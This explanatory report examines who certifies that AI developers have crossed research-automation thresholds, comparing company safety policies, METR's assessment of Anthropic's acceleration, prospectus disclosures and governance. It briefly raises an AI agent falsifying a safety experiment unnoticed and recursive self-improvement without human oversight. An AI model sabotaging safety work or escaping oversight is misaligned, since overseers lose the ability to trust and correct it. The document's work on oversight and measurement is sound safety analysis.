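# Who certifies that an AI research automation threshold has been crossed

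## What is an AI research automation threshold, and what does certifying one involve?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. This work includes writing and debugging training code, choosing experiments and running them on large clusters of chips, and working out what the results imply for the next model. Until recently people did nearly all of it, and the supply of skilled people was one of the limits on how fast the field advanced. AI systems that take over a large share of the work loosen that limit. The speed-up may also compound, because better AI systems can take over more of the work. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this loop, in which machines design ever better machines, and called it an intelligence explosion.

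Several AI developers have written thresholds for AI research automation into their safety policies. A threshold here is a capability or rate of progress, described in advance, that should change what a developer or government does once it is reached. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons for setting one, drawn from a two-day workshop of twenty people from universities, companies, civil society and government. First, it predicts that competing companies will hand most of their software research to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Staff who no longer write the code or design the tests would then be less likely to notice an accident or an agent that falsifies a safety experiment. Second, research could speed up so much that dangerous capabilities in cyberattack or weapons design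 arrive before governments recognise them. In 2025 the American and British state testing bodies examined models only ahead of external release and had no mechanism for following the models that companies used internally, where the acceleration would take place. Clymer and colleagues add that most of the relevant safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

### How three developers define the line

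Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed definition. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold, either of which is enough. One is for Anthropic to determine that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

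The other route is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. These criteria leave a good deal to the judgment of whoever applies them, because "expect" allows forecasts and "plausible" is a fairly low bar for a claim about causes.

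This route uses an acceleration factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a baseline period. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, meaning two years of progress at the baseline pace happen in one year.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generational improvement in models, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That faster pace must last several months. OpenAI doesn't say how many months, and it gives no metric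 for deciding when two generational improvements are equivalent.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which the company thinks a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Two concern machine-learning research. In the 2025 wording, a model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

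So the same facts could put a company over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Whether the company had reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level would depend on what "substantially" means. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold that doesn't depend on the rate of progress. Under their definition, AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research when giving them up would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers.

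### Doubled productivity is not doubled progress

In its change log for April 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that "doubled progress" meant doubled progress in overall capabilities. It had reworded the definition because an earlier version of its policy could be read to mean that researchers get twice as much done.

The gap between the two is large. In Anthropic's illustrative figures, a company triples both its computing power for training and the efficiency of its algorithms in a baseline year, which multiplies its "effective" computing power by nine. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a single year.

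If AI made every researcher twice as productive and changed nothing else, computing power would still grow threefold, because researchers do not make the chips. If algorithms improved twice as fast, they would gain 3 × 3 = 9 instead of 3, and the year's total would be 3 × 9 = 27 instead of 9. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, the acceleration factor is 1.5.

Even that is generous, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic improvement is proportional to the square root of labour. On that model, doubling labour makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast, and the acceleration factor falls to about 1.2. To reach a factor of 2 in this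 example, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because a faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain, and a model that gave labour more weight would yield a lower one. Still, a survey in which staff report working twice as fast is evidence of a factor well under 2.

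### Experts disagree about where the line lies

AI researchers would not all set the threshold at the same point. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers gave quite different answers when asked what milestones they expected or what evidence would change their view.

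Interviewees mentioned coding ability eight times. One professor's test was whether AI could write 10,000 lines of code, all correct. Others pointed to the length of task an AI agent can finish, measured in human working hours, and one of them looked ahead to 40 hours. In five interviews, the proposed sign was a single striking demonstration, such as success in a mathematics competition or the discovery of a new algorithm. Someone else wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. Another participant said it would be a major milestone if people could no longer understand at all how a model works, and several said the moment would come when companies stopped needing researchers. These events could fall years apart. One of the proposed signs appeared in the summer of the interviews, when a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but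 AI companies went on hiring researchers.

Participants also disagreed on whether fixed "red lines" are a good idea. Field and colleagues describe a specification problem that troubled both supporters and opponents. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. The companies' definitions vary in how concrete they are. "Dramatic acceleration" is close to what people fear but very hard to measure. A score on a named test would be easy to check, but a model could pass without speeding up research much, or fail despite speeding it up a great deal. One interviewee doubted that a sharp line existed, since he saw the change as gradual and already under way.

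Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Company researchers attributed the difference to their first-hand experience of fast progress. Sceptics answered that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Both explanations may be right, which makes it harder to choose who should judge whether a threshold has been crossed.

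The study shows what kinds of disagreement exist, but it is weak evidence of how common each kind is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and only 25 took part, the sample was not random, and one author devised the categories. The interviews also took place before a year of rapid change, and some participants may hold different views now.

### Four jobs in one word

A certifier is the person or body whose judgement that a company or model has crossed a threshold counts as official. The word "certify" covers four separate jobs, which different people can do.

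Measuring means collecting evidence, such as the scores of successive models on the same tests, the computing power used to develop each model, and what staff accomplish with and without AI. Outsiders can do some of this if a company gives them access. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data.

Judging means comparing the measurements with the definition to reach a determination, the formal finding that a threshold has or has not been crossed. Good measurements alone do not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put the evidence together. Anthropic had the same difficulty in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus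 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force. It conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This judgement is also separate from any judgement about danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger does.

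A declaration makes a determination known outside the body that reached it. Whoever makes the declaration can choose when and where to do so. When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, it disclosed this in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

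Acting means doing whatever the crossing requires, and the policies differ considerably on what that is. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for threats, systematically check its models' behaviour, search harder internally for ways around its safeguards, and publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. These plans don't include a pause, but in a separate appendix Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a model that crosses the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one.

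A company can also act without determining that it has crossed a threshold. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic's policy allows such a pause whether or not it has crossed any threshold. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, call their own thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so determining that one had been crossed would not oblige anyone to act.

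### A model or a company

A determination can be about one model or about a company's whole rate of progress, and the difference affects all four jobs. If the threshold is whether a model can replace a research team, a second evaluator with access to the model can repeat the tests. Testing one model isn't enough to determine whether the rate of progress has doubled, because that depends on a series of models, the staff and chips behind them, and what would have happened without AI.

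This is why two Anthropic documents from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the prospectus amendment of 10 November, it based its finding on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same distinction in their definitions. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's automation level concern what a model can do, while OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Google DeepMind's acceleration level concern the pace of progress.

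The usual remedy for a dangerous model is to withhold it, but when the finding is about the pace of research, there is no particular model to withhold. Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from safeguards for individual models.

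Four kinds of body could certify that a threshold has been crossed, either alone or by dividing the work. Developers do this now, and they have both the most evidence and the largest stake in the answer. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are technical bodies that already test models, mostly shortly before release. Independent evaluators, such as METR, and expert panels would be separate from both company and state, but would depend on whatever access they could get. Elected officials could attach legal duties to a determination and answer to voters for it, but they would have to rely on someone else's measurements.

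## What happened when Anthropic and METR judged the same threshold?

In risk reports published in February and August 2026, Anthropic argued that the danger from its models as automated researchers was low. METR reviewed that part of each report with access to non-public material. Between August and October, METR also measured for itself how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Because the two organisations judged much of the same evidence, the developer's judgement can be compared with an outsider's.

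### The February survey

In the February report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of that model, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence came from tests of AI research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which covered 16 people.

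METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and thought the survey in particular was worth little. The sample was so small that even if 16 people picked at random all gave the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues might disagree. METR also found the answer options too coarse and criticised the framing of the questions. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in such a small sample.

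METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which had concentrated on whether a model could automate research completely. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before that. Anthropic's current policy covers this under "dramatic acceleration", and the two organisations' later disagreements were all about that part of the threshold.

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But by the time of its review, METR had results from its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. The lack of such reports is weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, since AI companies do most of that work in private. METR therefore relied on different evidence to reach Anthropic's conclusion, and a reader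 who knew only that they agreed would not have learned that the published argument was inadequate.

METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, reword the questions and offer finer answer options. It also asked for more leading indicators, measures that move early enough to give warning. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review covering the changes it expected.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

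Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident of this than before because models were starting to score so close to the maximum on its most concrete tests that further improvement hardly registered.

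METR read a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

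Over a year, the difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 2 is about eleven days of baseline progress. In the earlier example, where a company multiplies its effective computing power by nine in a baseline year, a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold gain in one year and a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

Anthropic's public statement was therefore consistent with its estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought the statement understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". It published this criticism on 5 November, nearly three months after the report.

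METR considered it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. These positions are compatible, since a plausible event can still be less likely than not. The two organisations disagreed less about the facts than about how Anthropic should have described them.

### How METR made its own assessment

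METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had invited them, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which over that period is roughly half a year of work for one person.

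The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

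METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the published text, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. In September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had named the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and had said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

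Bot Mutiny also describes two disclosures that bear on METR's independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The estimate and its range

METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The original index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, so its models improved in the latest year about as much as they would have in nearly two years at the earlier rate.

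The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which allows for scatter in the data under one method of analysis. When METR tried other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely sped up, so the case for a large acceleration depends partly on which method analysts choose.

The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. First, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look bigger than they were. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case their scores would be a poor guide to real progress, and Anthropic's own trend would be the better one to use. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic was probably well short of its threshold, and if the second is right, it was close.

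METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. It stressed that this was uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous.

Some doubts concern the measurements themselves. METR was unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier real-world work. The benchmarks were also becoming saturated, which tends to hide recent gains and lower the estimate. But progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period, which would make a normal year look like an acceleration. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by using the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much as its baseline, but METR's baseline was not necessarily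 that rate.

METR saw more evidence than the index. Anthropic also showed it metrics on both main stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up staff, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it was free to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He may be right, but readers cannot confirm this from the published figures alone.

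### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A doubling counts under Anthropic's policy only if AI automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

It is less clear what started the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic had taken a similar view in August, when it was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came from other causes but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. One likely cause is a change in how companies trained their models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability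 metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have produced that improvement without help from AI.

Suppose Anthropic's pace is exactly twice the baseline and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase. If the baseline is 1, AI adds 0.8 and other causes add 0.2, so without AI the company would be moving at 1.2. The policy requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, or 2.4 in this case, so a pace of 2 would fall short. But the policy also asks only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that other causes may supply the rest. A certifier would have to decide which of these conditions governs, and at METR's central figures that decision would determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

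METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested this might come soon. A company can therefore come close to doubling its pace while its models are still far from replacing its researchers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This bears on another of the policy's conditions, which requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

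### Informed readers drew different conclusions

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text. The day after METR published its assessment, she wrote that, from her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She reasoned that METR had found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason this pace had continued, which are roughly the policy's two conditions.

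She also compared her estimate that researchers would need a speed-up of about ten times with informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models gave them about twelve times. The match adds little evidence, because METR had faulted Anthropic's February survey partly on the grounds that people are bad at estimating such things, and informal remarks are less reliable than a survey.

Cotra's view doesn't necessarily contradict that of the researchers who leaned against a crossing. They were answering a question about 15 July and she was writing in November, so Anthropic could have crossed the threshold in between. The METR and Anthropic researchers had also seen confidential data, so they knew more about the period they were judging. Cotra had the advantage of writing later, but she knew only that the data existed and had persuaded her colleagues.

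Readers' reactions also depended on what they had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz was not surprised by a figure near 2 and criticised METR's team for being surprised. In his view, people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and outsiders should have believed them sooner.

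He also explains why outsiders found the acceleration hard to see. Someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn as newer models entered the data. By Mowshowitz's account, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in late September, and the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line gave about 1.7. With more internal models included, the estimate reached 1.9, the same as METR's.

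### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it made its most consequential statements about the threshold in documents for investors. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and then amended it. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
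| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the past had noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

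Anthropic first presented late detection as something that might happen. A week later, in its amended prospectus of 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. The change is easy to overlook because few people read an amended prospectus for this sort of information. Rijo (2026) mentioned the new AI safety text in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an article mainly about the company's quarterly results.

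In the 10 November version, Anthropic removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It based the determination on expectations and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that more reports would follow.

METR published its assessment between the two amendments, but that does not prove the assessment changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had warned of an imminent crossing three days before METR published, though it had presumably read METR's text by then because it had to decide what to redact. METR may have influenced the determination, or Anthropic may have been moving toward it based on its own data.

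### How both November statements can be true

Anthropic's statements in the system card and the second amendment do not conflict, because they concern different routes to the policy's threshold. In the card, Anthropic wrote that one model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all its research scientists and engineers. In the amendment, it relied on the policy's other route, a doubling in the company's rate of progress that it can "observe or expect", which does not require any individual model to reach a particular capability level.

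Suppose a company's progress is 1.9 times the baseline with its present model, and it has good reason to think its next model will push that above 2. It can correctly report that the present model falls short of doubling the baseline. Under Anthropic's policy, it can also determine that the threshold is met, because it expects to reach double.

A determination of this kind avoids most of the dispute between Anthropic and METR, which was about past acceleration, such as whether July's figure was better described as "less than 2" or "roughly 2". Even if the true figure for October was 1.4, a company could still expect to reach 2 in the following year. METR's finding that nothing obvious stood in the way gives some support to such an expectation. But METR did not publish a forecast for future models, and Anthropic's redactions prevented it from communicating "forecasts of metrics for future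 models", among other things. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The criterion is also met as soon as Anthropic expects a doubling, so under the policy's wording its determination will still have been correct even if the doubling never comes. That makes the determination hard to refute later as well as hard to check now.

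The policy already included the word "expect" when Anthropic wrote its August report. One leading indicator was at 1.97 in July, and AI was helping to sustain the faster trend, so the company had some grounds for expecting 2 even then. It also had reason for caution, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the judgment may have changed between August and November partly because Anthropic applied a different part of "observe or expect", and not only because the evidence changed.

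### What followed the determination

On 17 November Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total. Investors were therefore considering the offer a week after Anthropic stated that it had met one of its own main safety thresholds.

Three days later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They reported that these abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. They did not need Anthropic's internal data, so other researchers can check this work more easily than METR's assessment of the company. However, public models lag behind the ones that a company uses for its own research.

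Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. On 4 December it released related data, its pretraining loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's curve in November. Pachocki proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

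Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" and that he was keen to work with others on shared measures for pacing development. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An acceleration factor calculated from loss alone would therefore leave out any speed-up from AI at that stage.

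## Can developers be trusted to certify themselves?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. Their procedures differ in who advises and who can object, but none of the three companies gives outsiders a vote.

### Who decides inside each company

At Anthropic, staff experts gather the evidence and draft a risk report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's scaling policy, then make the final decision. Under that policy, once they approve the report, it goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if a decision to go ahead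 depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

Employees can also object. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

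These rules cover risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The policy has no separate procedure for determinations made between reports, such as the November one. Readers of the prospectus can't tell who wrote the case for that determination or whether anyone argued against it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises on whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can review and reverse the decision. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which internal governance bodies review.

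### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust comes closest to being an outside check. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to demand an external review of all or part of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used this power by the time the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if he were a trustee, he would at least demand a review next time.

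The trustees may have seen no need, because Anthropic had already arranged for METR to review parts of the report. But those reviews were on less independent terms than the policy's formal procedure, under which a reviewer has to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish any criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that they had seen only the internal report and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

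The policy makes external review compulsory in one situation, when a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research automation threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls the second condition "a very high bar". Until Anthropic itself concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, only a request from the Trust could compel a review.

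The November determination may not have changed that. The rule concerns models, but Anthropic based its determination on its overall pace and on models it expects to build. Under a literal reading of the rule, no existing model triggers a compulsory review. Anthropic separately plans to have at least one outsider review its risk reports once it has met the threshold, so a review will probably happen, but the company can revise that plan.

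The Trust also generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The founders' own company will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees would need outside experts to challenge a technical determination, so the power to demand a review matters more than the power to appoint directors.

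### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model scored below the company's "indicative threshold for High capability" on a test of research debugging. This is evidence that the model is below High for AI self-improvement, and therefore below Critical. The test consists of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 bugs. Each bug is worth 2.4 points, and with so few bugs, chance alone could move the score by about twelve points in either direction.

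The score is also indirect evidence. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, and no formula converts the number of bugs solved into a measure of that help. OpenAI chose the test, decided what score would indicate High and ran the model.

The card covers four other tests of AI research skill, in which Astra had to write fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing open model, and compete in data science contests. OpenAI cautioned that the small-model test does not show whether Astra could run training at the largest scale. All five tests measure what one model can do, not how fast OpenAI's models are improving, so they can't show how close the company is to the fivefold speed-up that would also count as Critical.

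FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind lists neither of its research levels as reached for Gemini 4 Argon. The three companies define their thresholds differently, so all of them could be right, even though only Anthropic has determined that it met its threshold.

### The cost of a crossing

A developer has the most reason to avoid a finding that would seriously disrupt its business. OpenAI would have to halt development if it reached its Critical level, whereas Anthropic's threshold triggers no automatic halt. Anthropic is also the only company to have declared a crossing. This fits the suspicion that developers certify only crossings that disrupt them little, but one case can't establish it, and Anthropic may simply have been closer to its threshold.

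OpenAI's record on other risks counts against the suspicion that developers can't be trusted to certify themselves. It classified Astra as its first model to reach Critical for cyberattack capability, and so took on the expense of stronger safeguards. After an incident with an internal research model earlier in 2026, it quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. This account comes from a letter that members of Congress sent to Anthropic and that Rep. Casar's office published. The members asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs, and complained that it had not given them information they had requested.

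Competition makes each of these burdens larger. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if careful companies paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under both policies, a competitor's behaviour can affect what a developer does after crossing a threshold.

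Anthropic's commercial plans add a further conflict. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's main commercial goal is thus a development that its own safety policy treats as a warning.

### The benefits of a crossing

The same conflict of interest can also encourage a company to declare that it has crossed a threshold. A company that announces it has doubled the pace of AI progress is telling investors that its technology works, and the claim is more believable when made under a safety policy than in an advertisement. Anthropic's *Announcements* record that on 10 November, the day it filed its determination, it launched the roadshow for its share offering, a series of presentations to investors.

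Legal caution explains why Anthropic disclosed the finding in its prospectus better than a wish for publicity does. If Anthropic had wanted to promote the finding, it would probably have publicised it elsewhere. Zinner reports that the same filing warned investors that people might lose the ability to understand and control parts of the company's work. American securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, so once Anthropic had reached its conclusion, it would have been risky to keep the old statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. Legal caution does not explain why Anthropic reached the finding that week.

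Anthropic also had a political reason to declare that a threshold had been crossed. *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in September the company published data on automation and safety spending, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research strengthens the case for a slowdown.

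These motives do not cancel out. When a company has reasons to lean both ways, neither its denials nor its admissions are reliable on their own. If outsiders knew that it always leaned towards "not yet", they could discount its denials and believe its admissions.

### Rewriting a threshold as it comes near

A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's policy includes a change log, so readers can see how its threshold has changed.

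| Date | Change to Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research, and an older one for AI systems that copy themselves and survive on their own becomes a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests |
| March 2025 | It splits the research threshold in two: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the whole policy |
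| April 2026 | It clarifies that the threshold refers to doubled progress, not doubled productivity |
| July 2026 | It excludes a speed-up from AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere |

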